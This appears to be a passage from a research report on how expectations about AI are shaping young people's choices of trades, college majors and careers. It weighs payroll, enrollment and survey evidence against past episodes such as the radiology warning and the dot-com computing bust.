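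Learning electrical work usually takes four or five years, and an apprentice who quits in the second lacks a full qualification and has skills that few other employers want. Enrollment figures don't distinguish between apprentices who quit and those who finish. If news about AI attracts people less suited to the work than earlier apprentices, more of them may drop out, and the 20 percent growth in young apprentices will overstate the growth in qualified workers. Students may also be choosing the wrong trades. Lightcast, a labor market data company, finds that some trade programs are growing but that training still falls short in the occupations with the highest demand.

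Trade workers start earning sooner, but most data still suggest that people with a bachelor's degree earn more and face less unemployment over a career, according to Fortune. A rough calculation shows how long a graduate might take to catch up. The median new construction worker earned about $48,000 in 2023, WMOI reports, and the starting salary for college graduates that Huseynov quoted to students that year was $59,600. Someone who starts in construction at 18 earns four years' pay while the future graduate is studying:

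4 × $48,000 = $192,000

$192,000 ÷ ($59,600 − $48,000) ≈ 17 years

If the gap in pay stayed constant, the graduate would catch up at about 39. Tuition and student loan interest would delay that, but if graduates' pay grew faster with age, they would catch up sooner. A student who borrows for a degree and never finishes might not catch up at all. The calculation also assumes that the same person could earn either salary, but someone who struggles in class might be a much better electrician than accountant.

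Success stories from single programs are less useful. Altmire told Axios that all 24 graduates of a welding course at a Philadelphia high school had found jobs paying at least $50,000. He presumably chose an outstanding example, and a class of 24 is too small to show what would happen if thousands more students learned to weld.

### Dependence on data center building

Part of the demand for trade workers comes from AI itself, because technology companies are building data centers to run it. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Goldman Sachs estimated this construction had added 212,000 jobs since 2022 and was adding about 9,000 a month. In December 2026, Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* gave a new estimate of 319,000 construction jobs above trend. If the two estimates measure the same thing, data center construction added 107,000 jobs in about six months, around twice the earlier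 pace.

Other building work has been weak. The whole construction industry gained just 14,000 jobs in 2025, its worst year since 2011 apart from the first year of the pandemic, according to Bisnow's *U.S. Construction Jobs Lost Ground In December* (2026). Goldman's figure of 212,000 jobs since 2022 averages at least 4,000 a month, or about 48,000 a year, so the rest of the industry probably lost jobs in 2025. AGC reports that contractors expected less from most kinds of building in 2026, except data centers, power projects, and water and sewer facilities. Unemployment among people with recent construction experience was 5.0 percent in December 2025, against 4.1 percent for all workers, though building always slows in winter.

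Data centers need many workers during construction but few afterward. The same Fortune article cites the American Edge Project, an advocacy group with funding from the technology industry, which expects the boom to create about 4.7 million temporary construction jobs and 697,000 permanent ones, or almost seven temporary jobs for each permanent one. The US construction industry employs only a little over 8 million people, so the 4.7 million jobs cannot all exist at once. The estimate is probably a total over many years.

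Anyone who enters a trade mainly for data center work is betting that AI will succeed. A student who starts a five-year electrical apprenticeship in early 2027 will qualify in 2032. Companies may still be building data centers then if AI has become as powerful and profitable as its developers hope. But if AI has disappointed investors, construction could fall sharply, and the office jobs the student avoided might turn out to have been safe.

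Trades that serve many kinds of customers carry less of this risk. An electrician can move from data centers to houses, factories or repairs, though usually for less money if many others are moving at the same time. *Young Adults Report More Interest in the Construction Trades* (2026), from the US home builders' association NAHB, estimates that the country is short of 1.2 million homes. But builders also need buyers who can afford those homes, and residential construction was losing jobs at the end of 2025.

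### Robots and other long-term risks

A low AI exposure score does not mean a job is safe from robots. The scores of Eloundou and colleagues cover only software, so a plumber's score would stay the same even if someone invented a machine that could replace pipes. Robots currently work best in controlled surroundings and on repetitive tasks. A welder on a production line is therefore at greater risk from them than one who repairs old boilers, although a student might consider both jobs safe.

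The number of jobs advertised for beginners is a better guide to whether an occupation needs new people than the number of workers close to retirement. Nearly half of US tool and die makers, who make the molds and cutting tools that factories use, are over 55. Recruiters present figures like this as evidence of a shortage, and some firms do struggle to replace people who retire. But a workforce also ages when employers have hired few young people for decades, perhaps because machines or foreign suppliers have taken over some of the work.

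Someone who enters a trade at 20 in 2027 could still be working in the 2070s, and nobody can forecast robotics that far ahead. A physical trade looks safer than most office work for the next several years, which is long enough to complete an apprenticeship but only a small part of a career. Tradespeople would also be affected if AI lowered office workers' incomes, because those workers would renovate fewer kitchens and some would compete for the same trade jobs.

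## Checking the beliefs against the job market

A student who gives up on accounting because of AI may believe that a chatbot can already do much of the work, that firms have begun to hire fewer junior accountants, and that little of the occupation will be left in 2031. People can be right about what AI can do and still be wrong about how employers will respond. Researchers can test beliefs about AI's abilities against exposure scores and data on how people use it, and beliefs about hiring against payroll records. They can't yet check what jobs will exist in 2031, but earlier forecasts about particular occupations give some idea of how far to trust such predictions.

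### Which work AI can do now

People have a roughly correct idea of where AI can do the most. *What is Work For?* (2026) reports that 40 percent of white-collar workers are concerned about AI replacing jobs, compared with 29 percent of manual and service workers. The two groups rank in the same order on the exposure scores. In the US survey by Hartley and colleagues, workers in more exposed occupations estimated their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 21 percent on average, compared with 16 percent for those in less exposed occupations.

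A gap of five points is small, and other things affect fear too. Workers who use AI on the job gave an average of 25 percent, compared with 18 percent for those who do not and 20 percent overall. Among users, the more fearful half relied more on AI for programming and technology design, while the less fearful half relied on it more for writing. People may draw different conclusions when AI does a central part of their job than when they use it to draft a memo.

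Young people estimate how exposed jobs are to AI less accurately than they rank jobs by exposure. An April 2026 survey asked 1,000 British university students what share of UK workers the International Monetary Fund puts in occupations with tasks that AI could perform or enhance (Policy Institute at King's College London, *AI and the Future of Work*, 2026). The median guess was 40 percent, while the Fund's estimate is about 70 percent. Most of the German workers and tax advisers in the experiments by Lergetporer and colleagues and Brüll and colleagues also guessed too low.

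A low guess is not always wrong, because measures of AI exposure differ. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) deals with this by putting every measure on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaging them. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) averages five models to advise job seekers. It concludes that well-paid business and technology fields remain workable for people willing to adapt, while people who want safety can look for less exposed jobs in higher-paying fields.

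Young people also seem to distinguish between work that AI may take over and work that it may change. *AI and Early Careers* (2026), a study by the British careers service Prospects, found that would-be translators and interpreters who changed their plans overwhelmingly moved to other sectors. Those aiming for technology, engineering, or business and finance often stayed in those fields and looked for AI-related openings. Employers in the study named translation among the tasks AI was most likely to automate, along with routine content and information gathering.

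### Fewer young workers in exposed US jobs

The most detailed evidence on entry-level work comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, follow a fixed set of US firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month. They sort occupations into fifths using the scores of Eloundou and colleagues and compare workers of the same age. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three:

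0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI is 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. An earlier version of the study reported 16 percent, but its model adjusted for changes at each firm, so the two figures do not form a trend. On the simpler measure used here, the shortfall grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026.

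More than half of the 19 percent shortfall is an actual fall in employment in exposed occupations, and the rest is growth in other occupations that the exposed ones did not share. Total employment in this age group fell by only about 2 percent. The 19 percent therefore does not mean that AI has eliminated a fifth of entry-level jobs.

The gap comes from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations have not been leaving or losing their jobs more often, and their base pay has not fallen behind. This supports students' worries about getting a first job more than the worries of people who already have one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those in which they mostly work with it. Youth employment fell in the first group and was flat or rising in the second.

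Factors other than AI could explain part of the gap. Before adjustment, youth employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduces this to 9.1 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8.0 points, which is no longer statistically significant. Something unrelated to AI may have hurt graduate jobs in general, or AI may mainly affect the kind of work graduates do, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The gap is also wider in the ADP data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

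Students could also create such a gap by avoiding exposed occupations, which would leave employers with fewer young applicants. This is unlikely to explain much in the United States so far, because computer science departments were still graduating record classes in 2025 and the number of new majors had only just begun to fall.

### Whether the decline began before ChatGPT

In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank and co-authors used unemployment insurance records to estimate the chance that a worker in a given occupation was claiming benefits. This risk is usually 20 to 80 percent lower in exposed occupations, such as computing, than in less exposed ones, such as construction. The gap widened during the pandemic, when office staff could work from home, and then narrowed sharply from early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. In most occupations and states, the risk did not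 change abruptly when ChatGPT was released.

Many new graduates are missing from benefit records because they have not worked long enough to claim, so the researchers also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates of the classes of 2021 and 2022 were entering the jobs most exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier classes, and this decline also began months before ChatGPT was released.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that exposed and less exposed occupations had diverged before ChatGPT. But in their data, the exposed occupations had only returned to about their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and they fell below it afterwards. The two studies are compatible if an unusually good period for office workers ended in 2022 and a further decline followed. AI is a poor explanation for the first drop but a better one for a gap that kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest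 rates had peaked.

Frank and co-authors found only a tiny advantage for graduates with a more AI-exposed education. After ChatGPT's launch, graduates whose curriculum was one standard deviation more exposed had, on average, job searches 0.025 standard deviations shorter and starting salaries 0.003 standard deviations higher. The analysis holds the broad field of study constant, comparing, for example, business programs with more and less exposed content, so it doesn't show whether a student would do better to choose business or nursing. It suggests that learning to write or code has not become a disadvantage.

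### Why Norway looks different

*Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) uses employers' mandatory monthly reports to study all private-sector employment in Norway up to February 2026. The share of 21- to 30-year-olds working as software developers has fallen by about 18 percent since October 2022, close to the 20 percent drop the paper cites for young US developers. Employment of young customer service agents also fell relative to that of older ones. But across all occupations, employment of 21- to 30-year-olds in the fifth of occupations with the most AI exposure did not fall relative to the fifth with the least. The estimated difference is about +2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −2 to +7.

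Young people in Norway's most exposed fifth work mostly in IT, sales and finance, so growth in other jobs can offset a fall in software. The age range matters even more. When Hernæs and Kostøl copied the American design and looked only at full-time workers aged 22 to 25, the most and least exposed fifths moved together until early 2025. Then a gap opened, and by February 2026 it had reached about 35 log points, or roughly 30 percent:

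e^−0.35 ≈ 0.70

The gap in Norway is larger than the American one. It is also recent, and it may not last, because the two groups had also diverged before ChatGPT. Still, Norway is not proof that AI has had no effect on young workers.

Hernæs and Kostøl also tested how much the finding for 21- to 30-year-olds depends on assuming that the two groups would have moved together without AI. If the groups are allowed to drift apart as much as they ever did before ChatGPT, the interval runs from a 38 percent fall to a 74 percent rise, so the data rule out very little.

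| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US workers aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths of occupations against the rest | 19% shortfall by June 2026 |
| *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* | US benefit claims in more and less exposed occupations | Risk in exposed occupations rose from early 2022 |
| Hartley and colleagues | US job advertisements and layoffs, by exposure | No significant effect |
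| Hernæs and Kostøl, main result | Norwegians aged 21–30, most against least exposed fifth | No clear gap |
| Hernæs and Kostøl, American design | Norwegians aged 22–25 in full-time jobs | No gap until early 2025, then about 30% |

Much of the disagreement comes from studies measuring different things. A study of layoffs should find little if firms are mainly hiring fewer beginners, and a study of all job advertisements can miss a change confined to junior posts. Raising the upper age limit by five years adds many people who had found work before ChatGPT appeared. Researchers also interpret the same evidence differently. Hartley and colleagues cite a study of California benefit claims as agreeing with their finding of no effect, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite it as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

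National institutions alone don't explain the differences. Hernæs and Kostøl note that the Nordic countries have similar labor markets but different results. In Sweden, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quarter of occupations had fallen 5.5 percent by early 2025, which the researchers there attribute partly to higher interest rates. A Danish study compared workers who had adopted chatbots with those who hadn't and ruled out effects larger than 2 percent on pay and employment. Yet young Danes in exposed occupations also lost ground, much as in the United States. Adoption at a person's own workplace evidently did not cause that decline, but competition from other firms using AI could have.

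### Unemployment among recent graduates

Students are more likely to see unemployment rates than to read any of these studies. *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates*, from the New York Fed, part of the US central bank, puts unemployment among recent graduates at about 5.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Of those with jobs, 41.5 percent were underemployed, meaning their work does not usually require a degree.

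The latest figures by major are from 2024 and cover graduates aged 22 to 27. The first three rates below come from Ngo (2026), *US's computer science grads face 5th-highest unemployment rate*, and the fourth comes from Skinner, writing for the US innovation policy group SSTI.

| Major | Unemployment |
|---|---|
| Anthropology | 7.9% |
| Computer engineering | 7.8% |
| Computer science | 7.0% |
| Physics | 6.6% |

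Computer science has the fifth-highest unemployment rate of 73 majors, a poor result for a field that students chose largely for its job prospects. Still, 93 of every 100 computer science graduates in the labor force had work. AI also doesn't obviously explain why anthropology has the highest rate, or why the rate for fine arts is at least 7.7 percent. A student who used these rates to choose a major would avoid an odd mix of subjects, which supports the Economic Innovation Group's remark that it is unclear how AI would reorder the choices of students who look to the job market for guidance. The rates also don't measure the quality of the work, since a physics graduate who waits tables counts as employed.

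The Daily Upside reports that unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from an average of 3.1 percent in 2017–19 to 3.7 percent in 2022–25, and that researchers at the New York Fed attribute 64 percent of the increase to remote work, which makes beginners harder to train. That is about 0.4 of the 0.6 points, leaving 0.2 for AI and everything else. But in the payroll data, adjusting for remote work alone reduces the gap between the most and least exposed fifths only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Remote work may explain why young graduates in general have had a harder time since the pandemic, but not why those in exposed occupations have fared worse than other young workers.

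*Class of 2026*, a series of articles from the Economic Policy Institute, a US research group, attributes young graduates' difficulty finding work to a low rate of hiring across the economy. The information sector, where people expect AI to have the most effect, employs only 2.3 percent of young graduates. The institute also finds that the share of recent graduates in jobs that do not require a degree is lower than in 2017, although it has risen slightly over the past three years. Slow hiring hurts anyone who needs a first job, and students may blame AI for a problem they share with beginners in every occupation.

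Data on occupations also don't show what happens to people who never enter the one they trained for. A computer science graduate who becomes a schoolteacher is counted only as a young teacher. Orr and colleagues avoid this problem by matching each major's exposure with records of its graduates' earnings, employment and time taken to find a first job.

### Students' fears and employers' plans

Prospects, part of the education technology body Jisc, compared young people's expectations with employers' plans. It surveyed 710 users of its careers website in November and December 2025, half of them university students. Thirteen percent had changed their career plans because of AI, up from 10 percent a year earlier, and a third had considered doing so. According to Times Higher Education, 69 percent of those who explained a change of plan feared AI would replace the job they wanted.

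The Institute of Student Employers asked 30 of its members about the next three years. Fifty-three percent expected to hire about as many beginners as now, 27 percent expected to hire more and 17 percent expected to hire fewer. None expected large-scale job losses from AI, and they said market conditions, reorganization and budgets affected entry-level hiring more than AI did. The report concludes that students often overestimate how large and immediate the risk of automation is.

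That conclusion rests on only 30 employers. The percentages correspond to 16 firms expecting no change, eight expecting more hiring and five expecting less. Even if the 30 were a random sample, the true share of firms expecting less hiring could plausibly be from about 6 to 35 percent. They were also members of an association for firms that recruit students, and firms that have stopped recruiting have little reason to belong.

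Lancaster University's *Employers call youth worklessness a national crisis* is less reassuring. It reports that more than a third of UK employers had cut entry-level jobs. Among large employers, 46 percent had reduced such roles in the last year, and 60 percent said AI or automation had reduced them. Since the second share is larger, some firms must mean earlier cuts, or roles they have since replaced with others. Both surveys could be accurate if firms that cut junior posts in 2025 now plan to keep the number at that lower level.

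The survey by The Policy Institute at King's College London has a much larger sample, 506 senior decision-makers, and found that students and employers gave similar answers when they judged the same thing. Sixty-three percent of students and 59 percent of employers thought it likely that AI would eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, as Dario Amodei has predicted it could. Similar shares (60 and 62 percent) expected AI to make the job market much tougher for current students by the time they graduate. The same gap did appear when students judged the whole economy and employers judged only their own organization. Sixty-two percent of students expected AI to replace more than a quarter of entry-level roles within three years, compared with 26 percent of employers.

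Employers share students' fears about the economy, but not about their own firms. They know their own budgets, so their plans are probably the better guide to the next year or two. After that, the plans may change with the technology. Half of the employers said that if AI left them needing fewer staff, they would regard redundancies as a straightforward decision or a positive step. Even if hiring holds steady, jobs may be hard to get because more graduates may compete for each one, and the work itself may be different. *Employers value human skills as AI reshapes early careers* (Tyler, 2026) describes a 2026 survey in which 87 percent of employers expected AI to reshape entry-level roles.

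### How far informed forecasts disagree

Students who look to experts for longer-term forecasts will find that they disagree. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews leading AI researchers, wrote that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030. In a debate that Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil estimated that full automation was as likely to come after 2040 as before.

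Someone who starts a four-year degree in 2027 will graduate in 2031. If Patel is right, AI will have caught up with the best people in the field in 2030. On Erdil's median, the graduate would have nine years of work before AI could replace everyone, though much of the job would change along the way. Firms may take years to reorganize around a system that can match an expert, so part of the ten-year difference between the forecasts may be a disagreement about how quickly employers will use AI. Despite this later median, Erdil said in the same debate that there was about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029.

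A forecaster's view can change before a student finishes a degree. Patel has changed his since earlier in 2026, when he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Amodei has also changed position since his 2025 warning, according to the Policy Institute, and now suggests that jobs will adapt. Students who chose a field because of that warning are still in it.

### What became of the 47 percent

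In 2013, the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne circulated their study of automation risk, which a journal published in 2017. Together with a group of machine learning researchers, they judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations, then used a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702. They estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two. As *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (2023) points out, Frey and Osborne compared their scores only with education and wages, so the study did not show whether a high score leads to unemployment. A rival estimate, based on the skills that individual workers reported using, put only 9 percent of US workers at high risk.

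US employment has not fallen by anything close to 47 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 136 million jobs on US payrolls in 2013 and about 158 million in 2025. This is only a loose test, because Frey and Osborne estimated what computers could do and did not forecast how many jobs would disappear. Many readers took the 47 percent figure as a forecast of job losses anyway, and students may now misread exposure scores in a similar way.

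The scores for single occupations are more useful to anyone choosing a field. Frey and Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94 percent chance of automation, and roofers 90 percent. Application software developers and writers each got 4 percent, and graphic designers 8 percent. A student who followed this list in 2013 would have chosen software over accounting. But the number of US accountants and auditors grew from about 1.3 million in 2012 to about 1.6 million in 2024. Software was an excellent choice for most of the decade after 2013, but the decline among young workers is now clearest there.

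The researchers had expected creative and social work to resist automation and routine work to be automated first. But language models turned out to be good at writing, drawing and programming. Every list of safe jobs depends on a theory of what will be hard to automate, and this one held up for less than ten years. Today's lists assume physical work will stay hard to automate.

### The advice to stop training radiologists

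Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He predicted that software would read medical images better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. His forecast concerned one well-defined occupation and came with career advice.

Medical students took such warnings seriously. In *Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Canadian Medical Students' Preference for Radiology Specialty*, Gong, Nugent, Guest and colleagues (2019) surveyed 322 students. Two-thirds thought AI would reduce demand for radiologists. Of those who would otherwise have ranked radiology first, one in six said anxiety about AI kept them from considering it. In *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology*, Sit, Srinivasan, Amlani and colleagues (2020) surveyed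 484 students and found that 49 percent were less likely to consider the specialty because of AI. Both surveys measured intentions, so some of the students who were put off may still have become radiologists.

Those who stayed away from radiology missed a very good job market. Deena Mousa wrote in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that US diagnostic radiology training programs offered a record 1,208 places that year. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 percent more than in 2015, and hospitals had trouble filling vacancies. The Royal College of Radiologists estimated in 2024 that Britain had about 30 percent fewer radiologists than it needed.

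Hinton was largely right about the direction of the technology, since hundreds of programs can now detect particular conditions in scans. But he mistakenly treated reading images as the whole job. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time on it. The rest went to work such as talking to other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. Software that recognizes one condition does not replace a doctor who has to notice anything that might be wrong. Regulators and insurers still want a physician to take responsibility. When scans become faster to read, doctors can order more of them, which may leave radiologists as busy as before. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that his prediction had been too broad and wrong about timing, but not about direction.

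Radiology shows that an occupation can grow while AI improves at its best-known task, but it is weaker evidence about junior office jobs. The law requires radiologists to be licensed, and demand for scans was rising anyway, whereas a firm can stop hiring junior copywriters whenever it chooses. A student entering medical school now would finish training in the late 2030s and may not do as well as radiologists have over the past decade, because general-purpose AI systems can do far more than the image software of 2016.

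Radiologists take so long to train that it is risky either to follow or to ignore advice to stop training them. If a country had stopped in 2016 and resumed in 2021, its first new radiologists would have qualified in about 2026, even with medical school graduates ready to start. If a country trains too many and AI then takes over the work, those specialists will have few other uses for a decade of study.

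### Which beliefs hold up

The belief that entry-level jobs have become harder to find is correct. The job site Adzuna reported in June 2025 that entry-level vacancies in Britain had fallen by 32 percent since ChatGPT's launch. About six in ten students in the King's College survey knew that these vacancies had decreased since 2022, a larger share than among the general public, although 19 percent thought they had increased.

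It is unclear how much of the decline in entry-level vacancies is due to AI. British vacancies of all kinds fell by more than a third between late 2022 and mid-2025, according to the Office for National Statistics, so beginners were not the only ones affected. Many students seem aware of this. When asked for the main cause of the entry-level decline, 25 percent chose a weak economy and 19 percent chose AI. The American payroll data offer good support for the narrower belief that young people in occupations exposed to AI are doing worse than other young people, and the latest Norwegian figures also support it.

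Expecting AI to replace more than a quarter of all entry-level roles within three years goes well beyond the recent trend. In the US payroll data, the shortfall in exposed occupations grew by 4 points in 11 months, which would be about 13 points in three years. Those occupations accounted for 57 percent of 22- to 25-year-olds' jobs in November 2022:

0.57 × 13 ≈ 7

At that pace, about 7 percent of young workers' jobs would disappear in three years, even if AI caused the whole shortfall. For the students' forecast to come true, displacement would have to be more than three times as fast. AI is improving quickly enough that displacement could speed up that much, but it has not done so yet.

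Workers' estimate of a 20 percent chance of losing their own job to AI within two years also looks too high. Hartley and colleagues cite data showing that about 16 percent of US workers lose a job for any reason in a year. If the risk were the same for everyone in both years, the two-year figure would be

1 − 0.84² ≈ 0.29

so AI would have to cause about two-thirds of all job losses, or add a great many new ones. The study found no significant rise in layoffs in exposed occupations. Strictly speaking, the workers who answered in March 2026 will not be wrong until March 2028.

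Current evidence cannot settle whether a field will still offer good work in the 2030s. It cannot confirm or refute one student's expectation that accounting will vanish, or another's that nursing or electrical work will stay safe for a whole career. Payroll data up to June 2026 cover firms that were still learning to use AI, and most of the workers at those firms chose their fields before ChatGPT existed.

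## Estimating what wrong choices would cost, and how to reduce the cost

Young people have to choose a field before anyone knows which beliefs about AI are right, so some will choose badly. Economists call it misallocation when people train for work that makes them less productive or worse off than an alternative open to them. Nobody has yet measured how much misallocation the reaction to AI has caused, because most students who changed their plans have not graduated. Estimates of the possible cost have to come from earlier booms and busts, economic models and a few experiments.

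### How young people could end up in the wrong work

A student can leave a field just before demand for it recovers. Someone who gives up computer science in 2026 because firms are hiring few junior programmers might have graduated in 2030, when the same firms could be short of programmers. Medical students who avoided radiology because of AI missed a strong job market.

Students can also crowd into work that seems safe from automation. More applicants for nursing do little good if the programs are full, and many new electricians could finish training just as data center construction slows. Even where there is room, each new entrant tends to lower pay a little.

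Some students will avoid a field because its future is hard to predict, even though it would pay them more on average. Others may decide that no course is worth the money and start work straight after high school. US enrollment figures show no sign that many have done this. Those who do can still enroll later, but each year of delay leaves them fewer working years to earn back the cost of a degree.

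Students who ignore AI can also make the wrong choice. A student may stay in accounting because it has always led to a good job, then graduate into an occupation that has permanently shrunk. This mistake is easy to overlook because enrollment figures show only the students who switch fields.

### The case for adjusting early

If AI permanently reduces demand for some kinds of work, fewer people should train for them. Students lose the least by changing direction. A 19-year-old who switches from accounting to nursing loses some credits, while a 45-year-old accountant who does the same gives up two decades of experience. On this view, the fall in computing enrollment may be a sensible response.

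History gives the argument some support. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares how the US job market adjusted to two waves of technology. After 1900, electricity and assembly lines raised the demand for factory occupations, and workers of all ages soon moved into them. After 1980, occupations that relied heavily on information technology began to pay more, but for 20 years their employment grew no faster than that of other occupations. When it did, all the growth came from young people. The paper attributes the difference to specific skills, because computer-intensive work in 1980, unlike factory work in 1900, did not resemble what other workers already did.

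A slow transition causes a loss because the technology's benefits arrive late and go mostly to later generations. In Adão and colleagues' model, making it much easier for existing workers to switch removes about a third of this loss. If they cannot switch, the workforce can adapt only through the choices of new entrants. An earlier paper by the same economists, *Technological Transitions with Skill Heterogeneity Across Generations*, found that recent technologies favoring cognitive work had a strong effect on young people's training and occupations but a weak effect on older people's. But both papers study technologies that created demand for new skills, and AI may do more to reduce demand for old ones. The model also assumes that young people correctly predict future pay.

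In *Field Choice, Skill Specificity, and Labor Market Disruptions*, Smeets, Tian and Traiberman (2025) estimated the value of students' reactions to AI. In Danish records from 1996 to 2019, they found that the mix of occupations changed mainly because new graduates chose differently, and less because existing workers switched. They then used exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues to simulate the spread of language models through the Danish economy, and followed 200,000 simulated graduates through their careers under three sets of rules.

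| | Students cannot react | Current Danish rules | No limits on choice of field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who change field | 0% | 3.5% | 26.7% |
| Average change in graduates' lifetime income | +13.3% | +15.4% | +24.6% |
| Graduates who lose income | 40.3% | 40.0% | 41.7% |
| Change in GDP | +28.2% | +28.6% | +29.0% |

Under the current rules, only 3.5 percent of students change field, yet this raises graduates' average gain by about 2 percentage points. Part of the much larger gain in the last column is unrelated to AI, because many students would change field even without AI if the limits were removed. GDP differs far less between the columns than graduates' income does, so part of what graduates gain must come at the expense of workers without degrees. The simulated students respond to AI's actual effect on pay, so the exercise estimates the value of reacting correctly. It doesn't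 show whether today's students are doing so.

A rough comparison suggests that American students have not overreacted so far. If the preliminary figures for fall 2026 hold, the number of computing majors at four-year colleges has dropped by almost a fifth in two years. Employment of young US software developers has also fallen by about 20 percent, according to a figure that Hernæs and Kostøl cite. If both declines stopped now, the number of students per job would be about the same as before. But enrollment will probably keep falling as small entering classes replace large ones, and these students' prospects depend on the job market in 2030.

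### How a reaction can overshoot

Even a sensible reaction can go too far when training takes years. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) describes this "cobweb cycle" using the example of NASA's founding in 1958. Demand for engineers jumps, but no additional engineers can graduate for about four years, so pay rises and employers complain of a shortage. The high pay draws more students into engineering. When they graduate, employers will hire all of them only if pay falls, and people start to talk of a glut. Enrollment then falls, which leads to the next shortage.

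In its simplest form, the cycle follows one rule:

next gap = −k × present gap

Here k measures how strongly new entrants respond to the job market they see when they choose. With k = 0.8, a 10 percent shortage of graduates becomes an 8 percent surplus about four years later, and then a 6.4 percent shortage. The gap takes 11 rounds, or 44 years, to fall below 1 percent. Likewise, a 10 percent surplus of junior programmers today would become an 8 percent shortage in about 2030. If k is greater than 1, each gap is larger than the last.

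The economist Richard Freeman used a model of this kind in 1976 to explain the ups and downs of American engineering. According to Kuehn and Salzman, engineering is prone to such cycles because its long, tightly prescribed curriculum delays the supply of new engineers, and because firms cannot easily find substitutes for engineers' skills, which drives up pay in the meantime.

Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that real students also look ahead, unlike those in Freeman's model, who consider only current pay. In Ryoo and Rosen's model, the number of new entrants depends on expected career pay, the appeal of other professions and how many people entered the year before. According to the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, which summarizes an earlier version, they tried several assumptions about what students consider, including current pay alone,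 and concluded that expectations are forward-looking. For instance, fewer new students choose engineering when many are already enrolled in it. Looking ahead lowers k. With k = 0.3, a 10 percent shortage would become a 3 percent surplus and then a shortage of less than 1 percent.

Students who look ahead still need reliable forecasts. According to the National Academies, some researchers who discussed the model objected that a change of direction is much harder to forecast than a continuing trend, and often shows up in the data only years later. The main question about AI is whether the demand for beginners has changed direction. Students who rely on the same poor forecast could all make the same mistake, even if they reason sensibly.

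Immigration can shorten the cycle. Since the United States expanded skilled-worker visas in 1990, employers have been able to bring in engineers from abroad within about a year. The National Academy of Engineering expects this to make cycles faster and swings in pay smaller. Tighter visa rules would have the opposite effect.

### Computer science after the dot-com crash

The closest precedent for the current fall in computing enrollment began in 2000, when the internet boom collapsed. The Nasdaq stock index lost almost four-fifths of its value in two and a half years. In US departments that grant doctorates, the number of new computer science majors fell from 15,958 in fall 2000 to 7,915 in fall 2007, according to the Computing Research Association's *Enrollments and Degree Production at US CS Departments Drop Further in 2006-07* (2008). Among first-year students at all types of college,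 the share who planned to major in computer science fell by 70 percent between 2000 and 2005.

The job market recovered much sooner, with US employment in information technology back to its 2000–2001 level by late 2004 (Computing Community Consortium, 2008). Yet the number of bachelor's degrees from those doctoral departments fell 43 percent between 2003–04 and 2006–07, because degrees lag enrollment by several years. Campus Technology's *Computer Science Major Counts Up Second Year in a Row* (2010) reports that total enrollment had risen 14 percent over two years while the number of degrees was still falling. Employers faced a shrinking supply of new graduates for about five years after employment had recovered.

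Neither model of engineers fully explains this. Students who looked at current pay should have come back in 2004 or 2005, and students who looked ahead should have come back sooner. In the Stanford history *What happened during the downturn in the 2000s?*, the computer scientist Eric Roberts blames a widespread belief that computing jobs would soon be automated or moved to low-wage countries. He found no evidence for that belief at the time and plenty against it. A reputation for insecure jobs can evidently keep students away from a field for years after the job market has improved.

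The precedent has limits. The same fear has a far better basis today, because AI can now do much of a programmer's work and no machine could in 2004. Part of the fall was a return to normal after a boom. Poleg, who charts US degrees in the field since the 1960s, notes that each earlier bust ended roughly where the previous boom had begun, and that the number of degrees later reached nearly twice the dot-com peak. Not every decline starts with the job market. Roberts (2016) says the downturn of the 1980s had different causes from the one after 2000, and describes universities restricting enrollment in the late 1980s because they lacked the capacity to teach everyone.

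Students who entered computing during the boom and graduated into the bust made the opposite mistake. *How IT Specialized Majors Pay Off* (Liu, 2024) followed Swedish graduates of computing-related programs. About 60 percent of the class of 2000 found work in the IT sector, compared with only about 20 percent of the class of 2003. Relative to other graduates, those who finished in the bust initially earned about 24 percent less than those who finished in the boom, and about 6 percent less after ten years. If the gap had closed at an even pace, the total loss would have been roughly a year and a half of pay. Liu describes a faster recovery, so the true loss was probably smaller, although the calculation leaves out people who earned almost nothing in a given year.

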